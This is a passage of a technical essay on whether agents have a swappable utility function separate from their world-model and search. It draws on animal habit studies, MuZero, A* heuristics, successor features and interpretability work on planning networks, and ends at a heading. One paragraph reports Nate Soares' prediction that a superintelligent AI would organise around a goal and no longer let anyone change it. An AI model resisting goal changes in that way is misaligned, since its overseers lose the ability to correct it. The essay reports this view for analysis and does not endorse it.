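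In people, the effect of practice has been much harder to find. *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) reported that people who had practised for three days kept responding for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had practised for one day cut back. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) described five experiments in which extra training failed to produce habits. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered study run by four laboratories, found no overall effect of the amount of training.

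People may still have habits despite these results. The laboratory tasks may have been too simple, the training may have been too short, or people may think harder when an experimenter has just changed something. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that demonstrating that an action is a habit is not straightforward. The usual evidence is a lack of sensitivity, which is open to the same doubt as the thirsty rats' indifference.

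People may not act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are accurate. In the study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, as its title indicates, what patients did no longer matched what they knew about the effects of their actions once the experimenters had weakened the link between actions and effects. Such a person could have a correct world-model and an unchanged utility function and still fail a test of the belief criterion, because their actions don't draw on either.

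### Changed rewards and changed routes

Devaluation and contingency degradation differ in so many ways that it is hard to compare how well an animal copes with each. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) made the comparison more directly in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. A simplified version of their design has two starting states, 1 and 2. State 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, where the payment is 10. State 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, where the payment is 1. People learn all this, and then revisit only the later part of each route, where one of two things has changed:

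- Reward change: 5 now pays 1 and 6 pays 10.
- Transition change: 3 now leads to 6, and 4 leads to 5.

Either way, state 1 is now worth 1 and state 2 is worth 10. Someone who works out the values from a full world-model should switch to state 2 equally readily in both cases, but someone who only stored a value for each starting state should not switch in either case, because the second stage of learning did not include the starting states.

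Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. They explain this with the successor representation, which stores how often each state s will be followed by each later state s′. If M(s, s′) is this expected number of visits, possibly discounted, and r(s′) is the reward in s′, then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · r(s′)

After the reward change, putting the new payments into r immediately corrects the values of both starting states. After the transition change, M(1, 5) still has its old value, so state 1 still appears to be worth 10. People did adapt somewhat to changed transitions, so Momennejad and colleagues favour a mixture of this shortcut and full planning.

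The successor representation therefore keeps the reward function separate, but M combines the rules of the world with the policy the agent was following when it learned them. This limits the benefit of swapping r, because the new values are still those of the old policy. AIQI's retrained predictors had the same limitation.

### Models that keep only what matters for reward

A learned world-model can depend on the utility function in a less visible way, by leaving out whatever that function ignores. The best-known example is MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2020). MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search without being given the rules of the game. It learns a network that turns the current position and a proposed move into a new internal state, and searches over these states. Training requires the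 network to predict rewards, values and the moves that the search will favour, but does not require the internal states to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines the idea relative to a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states. Two models are value-equivalent for these sets if they always agree on the expected reward of one step plus the value of the next state. The larger the sets, the fewer models are equivalent to the true environment, and if the sets include every policy and every function, only models that match the environment remain.

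Even when the code keeps the world-model separate from the reward, what the model represents can depend on the reward it was built to predict. If one route yields 5 coins in 6 minutes and another yields 5 coins in 60, a model that only has to predict coins can represent both with the same internal state. If it does, and the user then changes the objective from maximising coins to minimising time, the planner can't use that model to determine which route is faster.

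*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how well MuZero's model can evaluate policies other than those it learned from. The more a policy differed from those, the less accurate the model was. This limits how much planning can improve the current policy, because improving it means considering unfamiliar behaviour. MuZero's search partly avoids the problem because a learned policy steers it towards familiar moves, for which the model is more reliable. A new utility function would often make unfamiliar moves the best ones, so the search would lose that protection.

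### Recovering a world-model from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned the probabilities that govern its environment, whether or not its designers gave it a model.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, which the agent can fully observe. There are at least two actions, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is a deterministic policy that maps a goal and the history so far to an action. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives, and a goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. For any goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of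 success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and a perfect agent would succeed 90% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Each of these goals is a two-valued utility function over histories, so the agent has a utility slot. Richens and colleagues use the slot to make the agent bet on what will happen. Suppose action a in state s leads to state s′ with an unknown probability p. The procedure for estimating p is as follows:

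1. Pick a number of attempts N and a threshold k. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways, and let its first action commit it to one of them.
2. If it starts with a, it must return to s and take a there N times, and reach s′ on at most k of these attempts.
3. If it starts with another action b, it must do the same but reach s′ on more than k attempts.
4. Raise k from 0 to N and note the first value k* at which the agent starts with a. The estimate of p is k*/N.

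Because the agent can always get back to s, its chance of success depends only on p and k. The table gives the chances for p = 0.3 and N = 10.

| Threshold k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

A perfect agent switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.2 must also switch there, because choosing the worse bet at k = 2 or k = 3 would cost it more than a fifth of the best chance. With δ = 0.5 it may switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. In general, the error is at most

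√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Since N attempts require a goal of depth 2N + 1, the limit for this last agent is about 0.2. With 1,000 attempts it would be about 0.02. For any δ below 1, a tester can make the estimate as accurate as they like if the agent meets the standard at a great enough depth. But an agent can still lack information about very rare events. If p is 0.01, a perfect agent bets on "at most 0" out of ten attempts, and the procedure returns an estimate of 0.

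For goals of depth one, the formula divides by zero, so it sets no limit. The problem isn't specific to the formula. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent is perfect at goals it must achieve at the very next step, its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether two actions succeeded with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.02 and 0.01. The size of the probability matters when attempts are repeated, because the agent then has to bet on how many will succeed.

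Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more competent agents, and repeated the experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. The environment was small and fully observable, and the theorem does not cover partially observable environments.

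### Recoverable information and separate parts

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world-model. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show how the agent uses this information, or that the agent plans with it. An agent could be an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. If the actions are good enough, the procedure recovers the transition probabilities from the table as accurately as from a planner. But no entry stores a transition probability such as p = 0.3. To make the table behave as if p were 0.4, an editor would have to find and rewrite every entry that depends on p. The user can still change the goal, because the theorem assumes that the agent takes a goal as input, but there is no separate world-model to change.

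The procedure also requires the goal. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. Bennett said much the same of belief, desire and behaviour, where finding any one requires the other two.

The method recovers the true environment, within the margin of error, and not necessarily what the agent believes. If we assume that the agent acts almost optimally by its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. A tester could then give the agent misleading experience, run the procedure again, and check that the recovered probabilities had shifted while the agent still pursued the goals it was given. That would be a change in the agent's predictions with its utility function held fixed, though this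 conclusion would depend partly on the assumption that the agent has a model.

Researchers who can see inside a network can test it more directly, by finding a pattern of activity that represents the state of a game board, altering that pattern, and checking whether the network moves as if the board had changed. This closely resembles changing the umbrella program's forecast. Richens and colleagues object that using this method to prove that a model exists can be circular, since consistent behaviour under such changes already amounts to having a causal model. The method can still show where the model is, which their own procedure cannot.

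Coping with new goals also takes less knowledge than coping with a new environment. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, where X causes Y. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of values is after each action, and these probabilities are usually just as consistent with Y causing X. But if someone interferes with one of the variables, the agent needs to know which causes which. An agent could therefore pass every swap test and still adapt badly when its environment changes.

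### Goals that shape the model

Changing either the utility function or the world-model while holding the other fixed assumes that an agent first represents the world and then evaluates it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) rejects this order for people and animals, and proposes that the descriptive and evaluative sides of a world-model arise together from the agent's goal. For example, someone crossing a busy road attends to the crossing and the signal, while someone hailing a taxi attends to the types of vehicle and whether they are free. The paper takes the idea from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group different objects as cups because they all serve to quench thirst.

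In the telic-state framework, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal ranks probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that the goal ranks equally form one "telic state", from the Greek word for an end. For example, suppose six routes lead from home to the park. For a person who only wants to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into two states, those that pass the café and those that don't. The agent learns by changing its policy so that its experiences become statistically closer to those in a desirable telic state.

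In practice an agent can't detect tiny differences, so Amir and colleagues also treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than some ε. This version doesn't divide experiences into separate groups. With ε = 0.1, a chance of 0.50 is equivalent to 0.58, and 0.58 to 0.66, but 0.50 is not equivalent to 0.66.

Amir and colleagues predict that brain regions usually thought to encode either maps or values will turn out to encode both jointly, and they cite findings that suggest this. They also expect agents with telic states to learn faster when a reward depends on visiting several places in order, but they report no experiment that compares the two kinds of agent. The evidence from rats doesn't settle whether the brain encodes maps and values jointly, because a brain that did so could still respond differently to a spoiled food and a broken lever.

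The proposal's mathematics keeps the goal and the world-model more separate than its philosophy suggests. The probability of an experience is a product of two sets of terms, one for the agent's policy and one for how the environment responds. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of the environment and set aside how it acquires this model. If the goal changes from reaching the park to getting coffee, the telic states change, but the probability that a given street leads past the café does not. A tester could change the goal while holding these probabilities fixed, or close a street while holding the goal fixed.

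The proposal is stronger when the agent can't keep the detailed model and stores only its telic states. Such an agent is in the same position as MuZero after a change of reward. Because it stored all six routes only as "reaches the park", it has no record of which ones pass the café, and it must walk them again before it can act on its new wish for coffee.

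## Separating the utility function from the search

A planner can keep its utility function separate from its world-model and still plan badly after the function is swapped, because its search may rely on shortcuts that suit only the old function. Expectimax needs no shortcuts, but most problems, including backgammon, are too large for it. Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, gives the example of a problem with 100 yes-or-no variables, which has more than 10³⁰ possible states. At ten million states a second, a program would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ years to generate them all.

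### A* and the sense of direction

Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, works outwards from the start in order of distance. To find the shortest route from Los Angeles to New York, it first finds the shortest route to every city that is closer to Los Angeles than New York is, including Mexico City. Geffner calls this kind of search blind because it does not use the goal while it explores.

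A* (pronounced "A star") adds an estimate of how far there is still to go. It always continues from the state with the lowest value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to s, and h(s) is the heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining cost from s to the goal. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the destination. If h is 0 everywhere, A* is the same as Dijkstra's algorithm. If h is exactly right, A* goes straight to the goal. In between, as long as h never overestimates the remaining cost, A* still finds a cheapest route and usually examines far fewer states. Researchers call such a heuristic admissible.

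The objective here is to reach the goal by the path with the lowest total cost. It is encoded in A*'s goal test and step costs, where a user can easily find it, and also in the heuristic h.

### A corridor with an outdated heuristic

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 2, and each step costs 1. The goal used to be cell 4, and the program has stored every cell's distance from it. The user now changes the goal to cell 0 but leaves the stored distances alone. A* then examines the cells in this order:

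| Order | Cell | Cost so far (g) | Stored distance (h) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The search first goes to the wrong end of the corridor, examining cells 3 and 4 unnecessarily, then finds the new goal and returns the correct route. Dijkstra's algorithm would also have examined cell 3 but might have skipped cell 4, so the outdated heuristic is slightly worse than having no heuristic.

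The corridor has only one route to each cell, but A* would return a shortest route on a larger map too, provided that the stored numbers are exact distances to the old goal on the same map. Going from s to the old goal by way of the new one can't be shorter than going directly, so

d(s, old) ≤ d(s, new) + d(new, old)

The last term is the same for every s. If we subtract it from all the stored distances, none of them exceeds the true distance to the new goal, and A* examines the states in the same order as it would without the subtraction. The outdated heuristic therefore slows the search, but A* still finds a shortest path. Estimates from other sources, such as a neural network, don't have this guarantee.

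A planner that looks only one step ahead does much worse. It moves to whichever neighbouring cell has the lower stored distance, so it goes from cell 2 to cell 3 and then to cell 4, the old goal, as if nobody had changed the objective.

Both faults disappear if the program recalculates the distances from the new goal, which gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the five cells. A* then examines only cells 2, 1 and 0, and the one-step planner walks straight to cell 0. A planner's behaviour depends more on h when it looks ahead less.

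### Deriving a heuristic from any goal

Recalculating exact distances is easy for five cells, but in a large problem it is as hard as solving the problem. Planners therefore need a fast way to roughly estimate the distance to whatever goal the user supplies. They usually drop some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains, called a relaxation. In a grid maze, for example, the program can ignore the walls and count the rows and columns between a cell and the goal. Removing walls never makes a route longer, so this estimate is admissible.

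The same idea works for non-spatial problems. In STRIPS, a planning language from the late 1960s, each action is defined by the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Geffner's example has three locations and three tasks, and the agent can do each task only at the location with the same number. Moving from location 3 to location 1 makes "at 1" true and "at 3" false.

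A common relaxation ignores the facts that actions make false. The agent can then be in several places at once, and it never undoes anything it has achieved. Starting from location 3, the shortest relaxed plans have these lengths:

| Goal | Actions in the relaxed problem | Actions in the real problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 and 2 done | 4 | 4 |
| Task 3 done | 1 | 1 |
| Task 1 done and agent at location 3 | 2 | 3 |

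The last estimate is too low because the relaxed problem still counts the agent as being at location 3 after it has left. (Finding the shortest relaxed plan can itself take too long, so planners often settle for an approximation.)

The estimates in the table depend on the goal, but the procedure that produced them does not. A user can change the goal without writing any code, and the planner will work out new estimates. Geffner points out that planning competitions test programs on domains their programmers have never seen, so the programs can't rely on heuristics handmade for a particular problem. The utility function in such a planner is separable from the search in that it can be swapped, because the planner recalculates everything in the search that depends on the goal. This works only for goals that the planner can read.

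### Do heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but relatively little on the goal. For example, a busy person can start planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema by looking for a gap in the calendar. Similarly, straight-line distance is useful for planning road trips between almost any two places. He reasons that an environment imposes the same constraints on many different goals, and that the same few are often the ones that matter. A heuristic based only on those few is then useful for most of the goals.

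The corridor is only an apparent counterexample, because the program could have used the distances stored for the old goal to plan for the new one. If the robot can walk in both directions, the distance between two cells is at least the difference between their stored distances. The planner can therefore use |h(s) − h(0)| to estimate the distance from cell s to cell 0. This gives |2 − 4| = 2 for cell 2, |3 − 4| = 1 for cell 1 and |1 − 4| = 3 for cell 3, all of which are correct. The stored distances were information about the corridor, and they misled both planners because the program treated them as distances to the current goal.

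*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) stores distances in a similarly neutral form. A program calculates the distance from each of several landmarks in a maze to every reachable cell. It can then estimate the distance between any position and any goal as the length of the shortest route through a landmark. With landmarks at both ends of the corridor, the estimate from cell 1 to cell 0 is 1, which is correct. The estimate from cell 1 to cell 3 is 4, although the true distance is 2, because the route must pass through one of the ends.

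These examples support Wentworth's claim for one type of goal, reaching a certain place efficiently. The claim is weaker across different types of goal. If the robot has to spend equal time in every cell, or keep out of sight of a camera, its distance from a landmark hardly matters. Wentworth accepts that straight-line distance doesn't help someone moderate an online debate, and suggests that an agent with very different goals would need a general way to generate heuristics, such as relaxation.

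### Value functions learned for one objective

Many of the strongest game programs get their heuristics without using relaxation or landmarks. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. The network supplies a value function, which estimates how good a position is, and a policy, which steers the search towards promising moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) compares how several algorithms make their final choice. A* can compare the actual costs of complete plans once it has found them, whereas AlphaZero compares averages that consist largely of the network's estimates.

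Those estimates come from games in which the objective was to win. Suppose a user changes the scores for finished games to reward losing as quickly as possible. As in a depth-limited search that keeps its old h, the new scores have almost no effect in the opening, and the program still protects its king. They have more effect near the end of the game, but even then the policy biases the search towards strong moves.

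To get a program that loses well, the user has to retrain the network with the new scores. Reversing the sign of the value function would not be enough, because the network estimates who will win if both sides keep trying to win, and a player trying to lose will make different moves later on. The policy would also still favour moves that help a player win.

Wentworth's claim therefore does not extend to this kind of heuristic, which estimates one particular objective. But the training procedure can be run with a different scoring rule to produce a network that matches it. The planner p has a working utility slot if we define it to include both training and search, but if we include only the finished program, the slot remains but has little influence on most moves.

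### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, describes this difference as one between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out its response when it has to make a choice, as tree search does. An amortised optimiser learns in advance a function f that maps situations straight to good responses. If φ stands for the adjustable numbers in the function, the two methods are:

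- Direct: in situation s, search for the action with the highest score.
- Amortised: find the φ that minimises the average error of f over many solved examples, then in situation s simply return f(s).

The word "amortised" comes from spreading a cost over time. Suppose a search takes one second per decision, and a network takes a thousandth of a second per decision after 10,000 seconds of training. The network saves time overall after about 10,010 decisions. But if every new objective requires another 10,000 seconds of training, the search is faster overall for a user who changes the objective every hundred decisions.

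The two kinds of program also respond differently to unfamiliar situations. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing time, and it can find moves unlike any it has played before. A purely amortised program has to learn from a very large number of games, and its moves in a new position depend on how well the network generalises. Most strong systems, like AlphaZero, combine the two approaches. According to Millidge, people do too, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when a task is new and important enough.

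In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Millidge argues that separation makes an agent less efficient. In a fully separated agent, one can replace the world-model, the planner or the reward function without changing the other two. Such an agent has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case a later goal requires it. It also can't specialise its algorithm to exploit the structure of one task, or store solutions that only one task needs. An agent that will only ever do one task, or a few similar ones, can avoid all these inefficiencies. Millidge concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off, and that people and neural networks are only partly separated.

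For a road map with a million junctions, a table of the best next turn from each junction towards one destination needs a million entries, and a table for every destination needs a million million. The map itself has only a few million roads, so a program that stores the map instead can handle any destination with far less memory, but it has to spend time searching before each journey.

Readers of *Orthogonality is expensive* objected that the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, is only about which agents are possible. In the revised version, Millidge accepts this and distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that someone could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a finished AI can switch between arbitrary goals. Millidge's argument is about runtime. For example, AlphaZero's designers could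 train a version to lose, but its users can't switch the finished system to that goal.

Another critic points out that a robot whose goal is to win at chess can ignore the grain of the wooden board and still search for new ways to win. It doesn't need to store facts for goals it will never have. This is a good reply to anyone who argues that trained systems won't search for ways to achieve a goal because flexibility requires storing extra facts. But a system whose goal can be swapped still needs those facts. If the robot later had to identify the wood, it wouldn't have the information to do so.

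### Reward swaps without a search

Some stored shortcuts survive a change of reward. The successor representation, which may explain how people adapt to changed payments, stores how often each state is likely to follow. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends it from states to features, such as coins and minutes. The method assumes that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of the features:

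r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is the list of features, w is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. For a policy π, the successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected future totals of each feature, possibly discounted, if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. As *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) explains, the value of that action under any weights is then simply

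Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The weights define the swappable utility function. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) interprets each weight as a preference for one feature.

In the coins-and-minutes example, suppose a program has stored two policies, one that always picks the leaf with more coins and one that always picks the leaf with fewer minutes. The user then chooses the weights (1, −k), so that each extra minute lowers the utility as much as losing k coins.

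| Stored policy | First action | Coins | Minutes | Value if k = 0.5 | Value if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer leaf | L | 7 | 8.5 | 2.75 | 1.9 |
| Richer leaf | R | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Quicker leaf | L | 1 | 2.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Quicker leaf | R | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The program takes the action in the row with the highest value, which is L when k is 0.5 and R when k is 0.6. Expectimax makes the same choices but has to search the tree again for each k, while this program only multiplies and compares stored numbers.

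The program repeats the comparison in every state it reaches, a method called generalised policy improvement. The result is always at least as good as the best stored policy, and it can be better. Suppose the user wants few coins and many minutes, with weights of −1 and 1. After L, each stored policy is worth 1.5. But the program can follow the quicker-leaf policy in s1, where it gets 1, and the richer-leaf policy in s2, where it gets 4, for an average of 2.5. The program isn't guaranteed to find the best possible behaviour for every set of weights, because it can only combine the policies it has stored.

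The restriction to weighted sums matters more. Suppose the user needs at least 5 coins and doesn't care about anything else. The best plan is R followed by the leaf with 5 coins, which always succeeds, while L succeeds only half the time. The stored average of 7 coins for L doesn't show that the agent gets either 10 or 4. No weights for coins and minutes make the program choose the best plan. The user could add "at least 5 coins" as a third feature, but the program would then have to learn its successor features again.

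*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that one can guarantee a level of performance even for some rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. The 2016 paper also contains a theorem that formalises the idea that an agent should do well on a new task if it has met a similar one before. Successor features are a compromise of the sort that Millidge describes, because they let an agent swap objectives within a limited family using little computation, but the features must be fixed in advance.

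### Does training produce a separate goal?

Programmers chose where to put the utility function in all of these planners. Nobody makes that choice for a neural network trained end to end on a task, and researchers disagree about whether such a network is likely to form a separate goal.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope don't expect training to produce one component that holds the goal and another that works out how to achieve it, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. They cite Millidge's argument in support. In their view, a trained AI has a collection of heuristics that different contexts activate, and an observer may or may not find it convenient to summarise them as a goal.

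One reply to Belrose and Pope uses the example of a chess program that nobody has ever seen promote a pawn to a knight, which is legal but rarely a good move. The hypothesis that the program is trying to win predicts that it will do so when that is the best move, whereas a list of its past behaviours gives no reason to expect it. The reply adds that networks tend to learn simple general patterns rather than long lists. This is a good argument that goals can be useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that one could replace the goal, because a network could play the winning move without having a part that stores the goal of winning.

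Wentworth argues that even an agent with a single final goal has a use for a search procedure whose goal can be changed. Good search methods break problems into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, one can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a procedure that accepts any destination can solve both problems. Training also favours compact solutions, and one general procedure takes up less space than many special ones. If the argument is right, trained networks may contain a slot for subgoals, though the final goal could still be built in elsewhere.

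Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, expects a separate goal only late in an AI's development. He thinks the first artificial minds will be a tangle of improvised parts with no distinct goal, and their behaviour will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. A system that has become far more intelligent than humans will probably have organised itself around a goal, and Soares guesses that the goal will also be cleanly separated in its internal structure. By then, however, the system would no longer let anyone change the goal. A commenter doubted that greater intelligence would lead a system to settle on a goal, since people are the most general intelligence we know and often remain unsure what they want. No system of the kind Soares describes exists to test his prediction, but researchers can examine small networks that have learned to plan.

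### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in world-model or search procedure. The network repeats its internal calculation three times before each move.

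Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's activity. For each square of the board, the classifiers predicted the direction in which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

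To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then altered the network's activity to remove the short route from the plan and add the first step of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. At the last of the three layers, interventions succeeded in 98.8% of cases when redirecting the player and in 80.6% when redirecting a box. Similar alterations in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

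Changing part of the plan therefore redirected behaviour for whole episodes. But Bush and colleagues changed only the route, and the goal was still to get the boxes onto the targets. The experiment is strong evidence of a plan that controls behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether one could swap the objective behind that plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out in more detail how a network of the same type plans. They found that 59 of its 96 internal channels store future moves, and other channels mainly represent the targets' positions. Some connections extend a route one square at a time. When a route hits a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

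The search turned out to contain part of the objective. During training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so the network learned to prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for this preference in the activity that represents the routes, but found that this activity doesn't depend on route length. The network normally chooses short routes because it extends all routes at about the same speed, so a short one reaches the target first.

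They confirmed this with a level that had one route of 7 squares and one of 13. They started the network with both routes already drawn, each two squares short of completion, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. To make this network prefer long routes, a user would have to alter the way it searches, because it has no step cost to change.

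The search can be adjusted without changing the goal. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights of the connections that maintain and extend plans by 1.2 let it solve a 40 × 40 version of one test level. The network's goal is therefore only partly separate from its search. It has recognisable targets and a recognisable search, but its preference for short routes is part of the search.

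### Changing the goal inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came closer to swapping an inner goal. Their network had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and they identified 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position. They could make the network head to a different square by adding activity to these channels at that square. They scored each attempt by how likely the network was to follow the whole path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they altered one channel and 0.695 when they altered all 11.

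Altering the network's inner goal redirected it along whole paths, but less reliably than moving the cheese itself. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways that they had not found. A programmer who wrote a new destination into A* would not have this problem, because A* stores the goal in one place.

In a language model, the goal seems to be even more spread out. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid in text form and had it move one step at a time towards a goal square. The prompt worked well as a utility slot. For example, swapping the start and goal positions made no significant difference to the model's performance. The researchers could also read the goal's approximate position from a single layer of the network.

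They then tried to change the model's goal by altering its internal activity. They took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent, chosen so that no move was best in both, and copied the model's activity on one grid into its run on the other. Copying the activity at one layer never changed the model's next move in 456 attempts, while copying it at all layers at once always did. Both results concern only the next move, so they don't show whether the model would have followed a complete route to the new goal.

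The model also responded to things unrelated to the goal in its prompt. When Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This fits Belrose and Pope's picture of context-dependent heuristics, although the model still reached its goal in 98.9% of these runs.

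People who cannot find a goal to edit can still try to replace it by further training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. They then retrained 96 copies of these agents on a second object, and let all 108 agents choose between pairs of objects that they had not met together in training. The retrained agents still favoured features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them, so the second stage had not simply replaced the old goal with a new one. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could then significantly change what the agent preferred.

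## What maximising utility means for a planner that falls short of the optimum

Even a planner with a clean utility slot often fails to find the best course of action. A perfect planner maximises U in the simple sense that no policy scores higher by U than p(U). For an imperfect planner, "this program maximises U" has to mean something weaker, and the table gives four possible meanings. In it, pₙ(U) is the behaviour the planner produces after n units of computation, such as n rounds of Monte Carlo tree search, and U[…] is again the expected score by U.

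| Reading | Condition |
|---|---|
| Limit | U[pₙ(U)] approaches the highest possible score as n grows without end |
| Improvement | U[pₘ(U)] is at least as high as U[pₙ(U)] whenever m is larger than n |
| Best program | No other program that the same machine can run scores higher by U |
| Own setting | U[pₙ(U)] is at least as high as U[pₙ(U′)] for every other function U′ |

One program can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others.

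### Reaching the optimum in the limit

UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) is Monte Carlo tree search with the UCB1 selection formula. Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced it in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), along with a theorem that the probability of UCT picking a suboptimal first action goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The theorem covers problems with a fixed number of steps D and rewards between 0 and 1, and it requires the planner to multiply the UCB1 bonus by D because the total reward can be as high as D.

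The argument works upwards from the bottom of the tree:

1. At the last decision, the odds are fixed, and UCB1 tries each inferior action only about ln n times in n rounds.
2. One level up, the payoffs drift, because the search below keeps changing its choices. The drift fades as the lower level settles on its best action.
3. If the averages at the lower level stay close enough to their expected values, so do the averages one level up. Repeating this step leads to the root.

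Step 3 has a gap because the proof treats certain quantities as independent when they are not, as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. An action's reward in one round depends on the results of earlier rounds of search below it, so averages can stray from their expected values more often than the proof allows. They prove convergence for a larger bonus, which grows with t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), where t is the number of rounds at the node and s is the number of times the program has tried the action. For an action tried 20 times in a million rounds, this bonus is about 7.1 before any constant factor, while the UCB1 bonus is about 1.2. The corrected program therefore returns to rarely tried actions much more often.

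Their proof assumes that each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends it to random outcomes with fixed probabilities. To choose the constants in the bonus, the user has to estimate the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, and that gap depends on U.

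These theorems hold for any reward function within the bounds. If two functions have different best actions, the program will eventually choose differently under them. But convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee that it will do so after any particular amount of computation. A program that didn't use its utility slot for the first billion rounds and then ran UCT would also converge.

### A chain that hides the best outcome

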